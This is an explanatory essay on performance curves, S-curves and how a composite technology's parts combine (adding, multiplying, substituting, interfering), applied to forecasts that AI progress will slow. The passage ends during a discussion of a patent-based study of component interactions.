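# Composite technologies and forecasts of an AI slowdown

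## What are composite technologies, performance curves and slowdowns?

A composite technology is one whose overall performance depends on several parts that improve by different means. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an example, since AI systems improve through faster and cheaper chips, more efficient training methods, and more and better data. Predictions that AI progress is about to stall raise two conflicting intuitions. One is that having many sources of progress makes a trend durable, since the others continue when one is exhausted. The other is that the parts depend on each other, so the slowest one eventually limits how fast the whole improves.

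Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use the first picture. They treat AI ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, and argue that fast gains in reasoning took over as gains in the basic model faded. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues for the second picture, but applies it to the whole economy rather than to the parts of AI. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation to run. Jones calls such steps "weak links".

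The first intuition is not necessarily optimistic, nor the second pessimistic. Ge and colleagues use the first to argue that a plateau may be close, because once the last component in the sequence levels off, the trend can't continue without a new breakthrough.

### Performance curves

A performance curve shows how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with cumulative production, the total amount made so far. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) chose this neutral term because some writers use "learning curve", "experience curve" and "progress function" interchangeably and others distinguish between them. The usual measure is inflation-adjusted cost per unit. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered these cost data for 62 technologies, from beer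 to computer memory. They admit that the measure is crude, but it is available for very different products.

Two formulas dominate the subject. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates this as a cost per transistor that falls exponentially with time, which makes it comparable across technologies. In this general form Moore's law is

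C(t) = B · e^(−mt)

where B is the cost at the start and m is a constant. With m = 0.1, cost drops a little under 10% every year and halves about every seven years. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis the path is a straight line.

The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright had published a different regularity in 1936, from the costs of building airplanes. Wright's law has no calendar in it:

C(x) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

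Here x is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so it lowers the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. If b = 0.32, 2^(−b) is about 0.80 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling. The 200th unit then costs about 80% of what the 100th did, and the 2,000th costs about 80% of what the 1,000th did. Ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11% of its starting level, but each doubling takes twice as many additional units as the one before. Starting from 100 units, the first doubling takes 100 more units and the tenth takes 51,200 more.

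Solar panels are the standard example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price of a watt of panel fell from $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, nearly 21 doublings. The article gives a learning rate of 20%, which matches an average over published studies, but its own calculation of 19.3% contains an error. The price before each doubling was on average 31% higher than the price after it, and the calculation mistakenly uses 0.31 as b. With the formula above, b is 0.39 and the learning rate between those two dates is about 24%. Learning rates for one technology vary with the dates, region and measure of experience used, so a single quoted percentage is only approximate.

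To explain why cost might follow such a curve, McNerney and colleagues retell an old model by the economist John Muth. An engineer tries new designs at random, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and keeps a design only if it is cheaper than the current one. Successes become rarer as the current design gets cheaper. After t tries the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so it takes nine tries to reach a tenth of the maximum and ninety more to reach a hundredth. If the number of tries grows in proportion to production, cost follows a power law, as in Wright's law. In this simplest version, each doubling of production halves the cost. If good designs are harder to find, the curve flattens, and at a difficulty of 3 on the model's scale the learning rate is roughly 20%, as in the worked case. The model greatly simplifies engineering, but it shows how the learning rate can stay steady even as improvements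 become harder to find.

### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A · e^(gt), then Wright's law makes cost a constant times e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with m = bg. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year. The logarithm of cost then follows a straight line whether it is plotted against time or against the logarithm of cumulative production.

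Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the technologies they studied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the two laws are equivalent in the data whenever production experience grows at a constant rate, and that forecasters can estimate b well only when growth is irregular. Cumulative production rarely grows irregularly enough, in part because a running total smooths out yearly fluctuations.

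Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If annual production in the example above stops growing, cost still falls 10.6% a year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, the next 20% cut takes about three and a half years instead of two, and the one after that takes nearly seven, so yearly improvement slows even though the learning rate is unchanged. A forecaster who believes in Wright's law must therefore ask who will keep paying for production to grow.

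Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because low prices raise production and production may also lower prices. Our World in Data describes how François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer tried to get around this by studying military production in the Second World War, when the war rather than prices drove demand. Prices fell faster as output surged, then more slowly when demand shrank after the war. This supports a causal reading of Wright's law, at least for weapons.

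### S-curves

In both formulas, cost keeps falling forever. An S-curve instead starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the total number of cases in an epidemic. A few people infect a few more, the count grows exponentially, and then it levels off as the disease runs out of people to infect.

The most common version is the logistic curve, which Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, write as

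T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−τ)))

with K the ceiling, τ the midpoint and r the growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters. Drop it, and what remains is K · e^(r(t−τ)), a plain exponential. The two curves part very gradually. When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the plain exponential is only 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 11%, which can easily disappear in the scatter of real measurements, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. Early data therefore say next to nothing about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

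The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to these time horizons and estimated that its midpoint was June 6, 2025, which had already passed. They acknowledged that data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth. Astral Codex Ten points out that the next model released had a time horizon well above their curve.

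In percentage terms, an S-curve also slows down earlier than its shape suggests. At the midpoint, the absolute gain per year is at its largest, but the percentage gain has already fallen to half its initial rate. Observers can therefore accurately report either record progress or a marked slowdown at the midpoint, depending on which measure they use.

A technology may also follow several S-curves, one after another. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) describe in *The real cost of sequencing* how the storage density of hard drives nearly doubled every year for about twenty-five years because five basic storage technologies succeeded one another, each with its own S-curve. Engineers replaced one storage method with the next, whereas in a composite technology several parts improve at the same time.

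### Slowdown, plateau and change of metric

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the yearly rate of improvement. If a product's cost used to halve every year and now falls 10% a year, progress has slowed a great deal, but the product is still getting cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives antibiotic discovery as an example. Breakthroughs came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly after that, once researchers had found the antibiotics that were easy to discover with existing methods.

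A plateau is a period of years with little or no improvement. The same report gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Aircraft speed has stayed there, but a plateau can end. Burg and Ausubel divide the history of chip density, the number of transistors per unit of area, into six bursts between 1959 and 2013. In each burst, density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then barely grew for at least three years. Someone who looked only at one of those gaps would have been wrong to expect the plateau to last.

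A change of metric can look like either of these. If car makers stop trying to raise top speed and work on lowering prices instead, top speed levels off while prices keep falling, so whether cars have "plateaued" depends on which curve one plots. Nagy and colleagues point out that no single number captures a technology's performance, and that the weight people give to cost relative to other qualities may change over time.

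A claim that progress is slowing can be checked only if the measure is specified, because even similar measures can give different results. Burg and Ausubel find that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in an early period and every 25 months in a later one. For the same products, the number of transistors per unit of area doubled every 17 months and then every 33 months. Chips had also been getting larger, which raised the count per chip but not the density.

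### What makes a technology composite

A technology is composite in a useful sense when its parts improve by different means, and so need not speed up or stall together. One example is the electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) separates the stack, where the splitting happens, from the surrounding equipment and from the engineering and construction work. Components like these may get cheaper through distinct mechanisms, and what builders learn may spread worldwide or stay local. A single learning rate for the whole project hides these differences. Energy modellers can instead use what *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) calls a composite learning curve, which gives each component its own learning rate and adds up the costs.

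How finely to divide a technology into components is a matter of choice. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described complex systems as subsystems made of further subsystems, and called the point where one stops dividing "somewhat arbitrary". Physicists, for example, once treated atoms as elementary but later found smaller particles inside them. McNerney and colleagues describe the same difficulty in engineering, where an analyst can divide a machine into an electrical system and a fuel system or into individual parts, and the choice generally changes the measure of its complexity.

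Whether a technology counts as composite depends on the level of description. A transistor can be treated as a single part of a computer, but it has parts of its own: a gate that switches the current, a channel that carries it, and a layer of insulation between them. Burg and Ausubel link the bursts in chip density to separate inventions, including silicon gates and the use of deep-ultraviolet lasers to print circuits.

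Dividing a technology further has a practical limit because every extra part needs its own record and its own estimated rate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that the data often cannot support this without overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. A sensible place to stop is where the parts still have different sources of improvement and someone has measured each part separately.

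AI is usually divided into hardware, algorithms and data. Hardware is the chips and the machines around them that carry out the calculations. Algorithms are the methods that turn those calculations into ability, and a better algorithm reaches the same performance with less computing. Data is the information a model learns from, including text, images and artificially generated examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "compute" instead of "hardware". Compute is a broader term because a company can get more of it by buying more chips as well as better ones. All three have grown quickly in recent years.

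Ge and colleagues divide the same technology differently, into a basic model and reasoning. Their basic model includes model size and the choice of data, and reasoning includes later training methods, so neither part corresponds to hardware, algorithms or data. A forecaster told that "one part of AI" has stalled has to find out which division the speaker is using.

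## How does the way the parts combine decide what a stalled part does to the whole?

If a technology has two equally important parts and one stops improving, the effect on the whole depends on how the parts combine mathematically. Progress may continue at half its former pace for as long as the other part keeps improving, or it may slow a little more each year until it has almost stopped. If the parts are rival ways of doing the same job, progress may not slow at all. You often can't tell from a record of the whole technology's progress how its parts combine.

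### Costs that add up

The price of a wind turbine is roughly the price of its mast, housing and blades plus the price of putting them together. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, treat a whole product this way. Their equation is a composite learning curve, and to isolate the effect of a part that never gets cheaper, they reduce it to two terms:

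C(x) = a · C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b) + (1 − a) · C₀

C₀ is the product's cost at the start, and x/x₀ is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level. A share a of the starting cost comes from the part that gets cheaper with experience, and the rest comes from something like raw materials or labour, whose cost stays constant.

In their worked example a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, so one part gets about 19% cheaper with each doubling of production and the other 40% of the starting cost never falls. After a thousandfold rise in production, the cost of the learning part has fallen from 60% of the original total to 8%, and the whole product costs 48% of what it did at the start. On a log-log graph, a straight line fits the total costs over this range well, with an R² (the proportion of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.95 and a slope that corresponds to a learning rate of 7%. An analyst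 who had only the total costs would take this for an ordinary technology with a slow but steady learning rate.

The learning rate falls the whole time, which the straight line doesn't capture. The first doubling of production cuts the total cost by 11%, and a doubling at the end of the thousandfold range cuts it by 3%. Over the same range, the unchanging part grows from 40% of the total cost to 84%. Extending the line makes the error large. After a millionfold rise in production, the line gives a cost of about 0.24, whereas the formula gives 0.41, just above the floor of 0.40. By then, another doubling cuts the cost by less than half a percent.

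Ferioli and colleagues then applied the formula to historical prices of gas turbines. A single straight line fits these prices with a learning rate of 13% and an R² of 0.95, but the points bend, and earlier analysts had preferred two lines, the first with a learning rate of 19% and the second with a rate of 10%. Ferioli and colleagues object that a constant learning rate is a basic assumption of the method, so an analyst can't change it halfway. Their formula fits with an R² of 0.97 if 80% of the cost falls by 24% per doubling and the other 20% doesn't fall.

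The fit alone doesn't prove them right, because going from 0.95 to 0.97 is a small gain and the two-part formula has an extra number to adjust. They picked the 80% because it fitted best, without looking at what a gas turbine's parts cost, and they accept that the data don't rule out any of the three descriptions. But the choice of description matters a lot for forecasts. After a thousandfold rise in production, both the single line and the two-part formula put the price at about 0.25 of its starting level. After another thousandfold rise, the line gives 0.06 and the two-part formula 0.20.

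They also looked for signs that such mixtures are common. If many published learning rates come from a fast part and a stagnant one, low rates should be more common than high ones. In a collection of 108 studies with an average learning rate of about 19%, low rates are more common, but the difference is no larger than chance could produce in a sample of that size.

Each year, a total cost falls at the average of the rates for its parts, weighted by each part's share of the *current* cost. Suppose two parts cost $50 each and get 20% cheaper every year, and then one stalls while the other keeps improving. The total falls by 10% in the first year afterwards, half the old rate. It falls by 4.9% in the sixth year and 1.9% in the eleventh, because the stalled part makes up a growing share of the total cost.

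A part can stall in this sense without reaching any technical limit. The world has already made so much steel that building more wind turbines hardly adds to the cumulative total, so under Wright's law it barely lowers the cost of steel. Cumulative production of rotor blades is much smaller, and each new wind farm adds noticeably to it. Two parts of one machine can therefore have the same learning rate but get cheaper at very different speeds.

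### Factors that multiply

Performance is often the product of several quantities. For example, the number of parcels a delivery company handles in a day is the number of vans times the trips per van times the parcels per trip. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, if growth is measured in doublings or, equivalently, as the slope on a logarithmic graph.

For example, if three factors each double every year, the whole grows eightfold a year and doubles every four months. If one factor stops, the whole grows fourfold a year and doubles every six months, which is two thirds of its earlier pace. Unlike a stalled cost, a stalled factor doesn't slow the whole any further over time. If the other two factors keep going, the whole will still double every six months ten years later.

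Factors rarely grow at the same rate, and a stalled factor slows the whole according to how much of the growth it was supplying. If one factor quadruples every year while another doubles, their product doubles three times a year. The quadrupling factor supplies two of those doublings, so if it stalls, the product doubles only once a year, a third of its previous pace. An essential factor that was hardly growing can stall with little effect on the trend.

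Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when every factor is itself an S-curve. They multiply k logistic curves, each of which rises from almost 0 to a ceiling of 1, with their midpoints spaced evenly in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the logistic curve and α is the gap between one midpoint and the next. Each curve grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, per unit of time long before its midpoint, and hardly changes well after it. How fast the whole grows therefore depends on how many curves are still in their early phase. With three curves and midpoints at times 5, 10 and 15, the whole grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first, then about 7-fold, then 2.7-fold, and levels off after the last midpoint.

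They describe progress as exponential up to the last midpoint, though with a shrinking base. That is already a slowdown by the usual definition, because the growth rate falls at every midpoint. So the theorem doesn't show that staggered S-curves produce a straight line on a logarithmic graph. That would require a new factor to start growing each time an old one finished, but in the theorem all the factors grow at full speed from the beginning.

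The model fitted to AI differs in this respect. It multiplies the basic model's ability by (1 + γ₂ · reasoning), where γ₂ is a constant and reasoning is zero for AI models without reasoning training. Reasoning therefore contributes nothing until developers introduce it, and then it raises the growth rate. The fit puts the midpoint at 21 November 2024 for the basic model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten.

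That flattening hasn't appeared by the predicted date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported continued fast gains in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models did worse on tasks that need judgment. These results are stronger evidence against the predicted date than against the theorem, which only describes what follows if no new factor appears. Ge and colleagues said their assumption that AI's parts combine by multiplication still needed validation.

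### Methods that replace one another

Sometimes the parts are rival ways of doing the same job, and users only care about the best one available, as with the successive storage technologies in hard drives.

Burg and Ausubel write the density of transistors on a chip as a sum of logistic curves:

T(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Each wave i has its own ceiling Kᵢ, growth rate rᵢ and midpoint τᵢ. The estimates for the six waves are below, with the ceilings converted from logarithms.

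| Midpoint of wave | 1966 | 1972 | 1980 | 1991 | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (transistors per square millimetre) | 18 | 350 | 2,800 | 31,000 | 680,000 | 10 million |

Each ceiling is between 8 and 22 times the one before, so the newest wave soon contributes more to the sum than all the earlier ones combined. Over the 42 years from the first midpoint to the last, the ceiling rose by a factor of about half a million, or 37% a year (a doubling every 2.2 years). This long-run rate depends only on how much each new method raises the ceiling and how long the industry waits for it. The curves' outer edge, or envelope, looks exponential if the waits and the multiples are both fairly regular, but the shape of a single S-curve doesn't make them regular.

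The evidence for some kind of wave is stronger than the evidence for exactly six, so the number of waves is less certain than it appears in the table. Six logistic curves have eighteen parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly points. Burg and Ausubel compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Replacing two straight lines with two S-curves improved the score by 14 points, and going from two S-curves to six improved it by another 6 points.

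When methods replace each other, a stall in the leading method stops overall progress until a rival overtakes it, while a stall in a trailing method has no immediate effect. The plateau lasts longer the further behind the rival is and the more slowly it improves. If the leader is stuck at 100 and a rival at 5 doubles every year, the plateau lasts a little over four years. If the rival starts at 50, it lasts one year. A graph of the best available performance does not show the rival's progress during the plateau.

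A successor can also speed up the trend. The cost of reading DNA roughly followed Moore's law in the decade before 2008. Then new sequencing methods arrived, and the cost of a personal genome fell 81-fold, from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015. Halving every two years would have cut it about 11-fold. Muir and colleagues interpret the faster fall as a new cost trend that came with the change of method.

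Replacing a stalled part can also help a technology whose costs add up. Ferioli and colleagues suggest that competition in solar panels directs research towards whichever part is most expensive. For example, the high price of crystalline silicon encouraged work on thin films that use other forms of silicon. If engineers find a substitute for a part that has stopped getting cheaper, learning starts again from a new base. The 40% floor in the worked example therefore holds only as long as nobody replaces the stalled part.

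### One formula for all three

Economists have a formula that covers adding, multiplying and replacing as special cases. They developed it for questions such as how far machines can stand in for workers. *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025) gives it for capital and labour. With X₁ and X₂ as the performance of two parts, it reads

Y = A · (a · X₁^ρ + (1 − a) · X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the performance of the whole, A is a scale factor, set to 1 below, and a is the weight on the first part. The number ρ can take any value up to 1 and determines how well the parts substitute for each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is high, more of one part easily makes up for less of the other. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution because the elasticity is the same at all levels of X₁ and X₂.

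*The Formation of Production Networks* (2025) lists three standard cases. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, so either part can fully replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes a product, X₁^a · X₂^(1−a). As ρ approaches minus infinity, the worse part becomes a strict bottleneck, and the whole is only as good as that part.

Additive costs also fit the formula. Let X₁ and X₂ be how much of each part a dollar buys, relative to the start. The costs of the parts are then proportional to 1/X₁ and 1/X₂. Adding them and converting the total back into units per dollar gives the formula with ρ = −1, an elasticity of one half. So additive costs lie between multiplication and the strict bottleneck. The stagnant part holds the product back, but buyers can put what they save on the cheaper part toward the more expensive one.

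The table compares what happens when one of two equally weighted parts becomes a hundred times better and the other doesn't change. The last column is the share of a further small gain in the improving part that reaches the whole.

| How the parts combine | ρ | Elasticity | Improvement in the whole | Share of a further gain that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 1 | infinite | 50.5-fold | 99% |
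| Partial replacement | 0.5 | 2 | 30-fold | 91% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 1 | 10-fold | 50% |
| Costs that add up | −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold | 1% |
| Strict bottleneck | −∞ | 0 | none | 0% |

The other columns follow from the last one. For any ρ, the whole grows at a weighted average of the parts' growth rates, and ρ determines how the weights change. With multiplication, where the elasticity is one, the weights stay constant. If the elasticity is above one, weight moves towards the part that is improving, so a stalled part matters less and less. If it is below one, weight moves towards the stalled part.

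An elasticity below one also limits how much the whole can improve, however good the improving part gets. With equal weights, the limit is a 2-fold improvement at an elasticity of 0.5, 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. A technology with such a bottleneck might still improve a great deal before the bottleneck is noticeable. Two people who agree that AI or solar power has a bottleneck may expect quite different progress over the next five years if one assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and the other 0.9.

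Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to automation in the American economy. They set the elasticity between tasks below one, so every task is essential and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones concludes that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Within a single task, though, Jones and Tonetti treat machines and labour as perfect substitutes. Nesting the two kinds of combination in this way is probably closer to most real technologies than any single ρ. For instance, storage methods replaced each other inside the hard drive, but no amount of storage makes up for a missing processor.

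### Parts that interfere with each other

Wind power doesn't fit well with the assumption so far that each part improves independently and only the results are combined. Ferioli and colleagues report average learning rates of 7% for manufacturing turbines, 9% for turbines installed and ready to run, and 13% for the electricity they produce. They explain the pattern by the way the parts affect each other. A more advanced blade may cost more to make but still lower the cost of electricity because it has better aerodynamics. A change that looks like a setback for one part can therefore improve the whole, and the reverse is also possible.

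McNerney and colleagues built a model of a technology whose parts interfere with each other. The technology has n parts, each with a cost, and the total cost is their sum. A part can be a piece of equipment or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Changing one part also changes the cost of some others, and a table that engineers call a design structure matrix records which parts affect which. The model then repeats four steps:

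1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up the group of parts whose costs depend on it, including the part itself. McNerney and colleagues call this group a cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise keep the old design.

In the simplest version, every cluster has the same size, d. With d = 1 the model works like Muth's random search, where successes become rarer as the cost falls. In larger clusters they become rarer faster, because several random draws have to come out low together. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, halving a cluster's cost makes the next success half as likely when the cluster has one member and one-sixteenth as likely when it has four. In general, halving the cost makes the next success 2^(γd) times less likely, where γ is the difficulty scale from Muth's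 model and equals 1 when all costs are equally likely.

Each success removes, on average, about the same fraction of the remaining cost. So every halving of cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts as the halving before it. Cost then follows a power law in the number of attempts t:

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

This has the same form as Wright's law, with b = 1/(γd). For γ = 1, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by 21% if d = 3 and by 7% if d = 10, compared with 50% in Muth's simplest case.

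The exponent does not depend on the number of parts, n. With more parts, each cluster comes up less often, so every stage takes longer by the same factor. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a larger n lengthens the flat stretch at the beginning but does not change the eventual slope. In this model, then, neither intuition about composite technologies is right as it stands. Ten parts that don't affect each other have the same long-run learning rate as one part, but more connections between parts slow progress.

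Real designs have clusters of different sizes. A part can become cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part whose cluster includes it. Redesigning the smallest cluster that contains a part is by far the most likely to lower its cost, so the size of that cluster determines how fast the part improves in the long run. The part whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and it eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that part's smallest cluster the design complexity, d*, and the exponent becomes 1/(γd*).

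Suppose that redesigning part A changes only A, redesigning B changes A and B, and redesigning C changes all three. The smallest clusters containing A, B and C respectively have one, two and three members, so d* is 3 and the learning rate is 21% if γ = 1. Now add a part D whose redesign affects only D and C. Engineers can improve C through a cluster of two, so d* falls to 2 and the learning rate rises to 29%. The design now has more parts and connections, but it improves faster because D provides an easier way to improve C, the bottleneck.

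The model also explains why some technologies improve in jumps. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven parts, 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts tied for slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. These parts kept similar shares of the cost, their random ups and downs partly averaged out, and the total fell fairly steadily. In another design, the slowest part had a smallest cluster of four and the next slowest had two. The slowest part came to make up most of the cost.

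In individual histories of that second design, the total cost falls in steps separated by long waits. The waits arise because, with γ = 1, cutting the cost of a cluster of four to a tenth makes further success 10,000 times less likely, compared with 100 times for a cluster of two. When a redesign succeeds, the new cost can fall anywhere below the old one, so the cut is often large. The total then drops sharply too, because this part makes up most of it. For a while afterwards, the next slowest part matters more and progress is quicker, until the slowest part limits progress again.

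The model has several limitations for forecasting. Its engineers try designs blindly and learn nothing from earlier attempts. The connections between parts never change, although redesigning them is a common way to make progress. Nobody counts attempts, so researchers use cumulative production, research spending or time instead. The difficulty γ is hard to measure separately from design complexity. The model also lets the cost of every part fall arbitrarily close to zero, so a bottleneck slows progress but never ends it. A part with a fixed material cost would bring back the floor from the gas turbine formula.

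Outside reaction was favourable, though the model had not yet been tested much. MIT News quotes the economist Koen Frenken, who called it a "long-awaited theory" of learning curves and suggested that firms should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones. Jessika Trancik, who helped develop the model, thought it most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, a later empirical study, reports results in the direction the model predicts.

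### Reading a smooth past trend

Forecasters usually start with a record of the whole technology, but a smooth record contains less information about the future than it seems to. If all the parts have improved at the same rate, the constant-elasticity formula gives the same path for every value of ρ. Two parts that both double every year produce a whole that doubles every year, whether they are perfect substitutes or strict bottlenecks. The record can be used to help work out how the parts combine only if it includes years when one part improved faster or slower than the others. Those years deserve more attention than the long straight stretches, even though they may look like noise.

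Where the total cost is the sum of the parts' costs, it also helps to break down the current cost. If the share of the slowest-improving part has been rising, the slowdown has already begun, even if a straight line still fits the total. This matters little for short forecasts. Ferioli and colleagues describe a study by Armen Alchian, who extended learning curves for airframes over an average of 2.7 further doublings of production and missed the actual labour needed by about 22%. For wind power, a forecast made with 1995 data over 3.2 doublings gave an installation cost of €1,160 per kilowatt in 2004, when the actual range was €900 to €1,100. Errors of that size are tolerable for many purposes, but the gas turbine fits differ more than threefold when extended ten doublings beyond the data.

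When factors multiply, the total can grow steadily even as the source of that growth changes. Three factors might each have supplied a third of the growth at first, while one supplies all of it today. The graph of the total would look the same, but a stall in that one factor would now stop the growth entirely. A forecaster therefore needs each factor's recent growth rate rather than its average over the whole record.

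When methods replace each other, a smooth envelope mainly shows that past successors arrived on time. The current leader's curve can't show whether the next one will. The best evidence is whether a method that is still worse than the leader is improving faster, and how long it would take to catch up. Burg and Ausubel fitted a further S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and projected one or possibly two more waves before density levels off. They called this a "speculative leap", and six points are too few to support a much firmer forecast.

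If McNerney and colleagues are right, a technology whose parts interfere with each other probably has one dominant bottleneck if it has always improved in jumps, and several flat years are normal for it. The same flat years would be much more surprising in such a technology with a long record of steady improvement, and a better reason to think that something has changed.

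## Do composite technologies keep improving for longer than single ones?

Two models of composite technologies give different answers. Ge and colleagues' theorem implies that every extra part makes the trend longer. For example, six parts whose S-curves have midpoints five years apart would keep a technology growing for 30 years. In McNerney and colleagues' interaction model, the trend never ends, so extra parts don't lengthen it.

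Nobody appears to have tested either prediction by comparing how long trends last in technologies with many parts and in those with few. Researchers have studied how well old trends predict later costs, why some technologies improve faster than others, and how often progress stops. Most of this evidence is about how quickly or steadily technologies improve, and quick or steady progress doesn't necessarily last long.

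### Forecasts tested on old data

Much of the statistical evidence comes from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost and production records at the Santa Fe Institute. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues studied 62 technologies, grouped into chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a mixed category, with records covering 10 to 39 years each.

They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Four of the formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and a formula by Goddard in which cost depends only on the current year's output. Of the other two, one used annual and cumulative production, and the other used time and cumulative production.

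Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, and the formula that used both annual and cumulative production did worse over long ones. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was left out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

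Forecast errors grew steadily with the time horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the square root of the absolute logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost. This measure started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year, which means forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. A technology whose cost falls 10% a year becomes about eight times cheaper in twenty years, so a forecast that is off by a factor of three usually still gets the direction right.

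An average error across 62 technologies doesn't show how far to trust a particular forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated error bars for individual technologies by modelling cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. Fitting a straight line through the data instead assumes that cost will return to the line after a bad year.

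Their forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. If shocks in different years are independent, the variance of its error τ years ahead is roughly

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. With only five past changes to go on, the second term becomes the larger one when the forecast looks more than five years ahead.

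Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. Once they divided the errors by each technology's own volatility, the errors for beer, transistors and polystyrene all followed about the same distribution. This required assuming that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Without that assumption, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. More than 11 years ahead, actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast. This may mean that trends fade, but few records are long enough to test it.

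The error bars also show how long costs must go without a net fall before that is good evidence against a trend. Solar module costs fell about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By the same formula, the chance of no net fall in price is about one in seven over five years and about one in twelve over ten. Transistor costs fell much faster relative to their shocks, so their chance of no net fall over five years is about one in a thousand. Five years without a net fall would therefore be strong evidence that the transistor trend had ended, but only weak evidence for solar.

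These tests show that trends often continue for a decade or two, but they do not show that trends last longer in composite technologies, because neither study sorted its technologies by the number or kind of their parts. Accurate forecasts are also not evidence of lasting progress. Refined cane sugar had some of the smallest forecast errors in the 2013 study, yet Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant fall in its cost.

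### Interactions and speed

The interaction model predicts that a technology improves more slowly if a change to one part forces changes in many others. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee tested this on 27 technological domains, such as batteries, aircraft and medical scanners, whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year.

Engineers can map how components interact by interviewing the people who design each one, but this takes a lot of work, and Basnet and Magee found only one such map for a domain with a known improvement rate. So they counted words in patents instead. Two readers searched 60 patents from five domains for descriptions of side effects, conflicts between functions, and components that had to be matched to each other. They noted 30 words that tended to appear in these passages.

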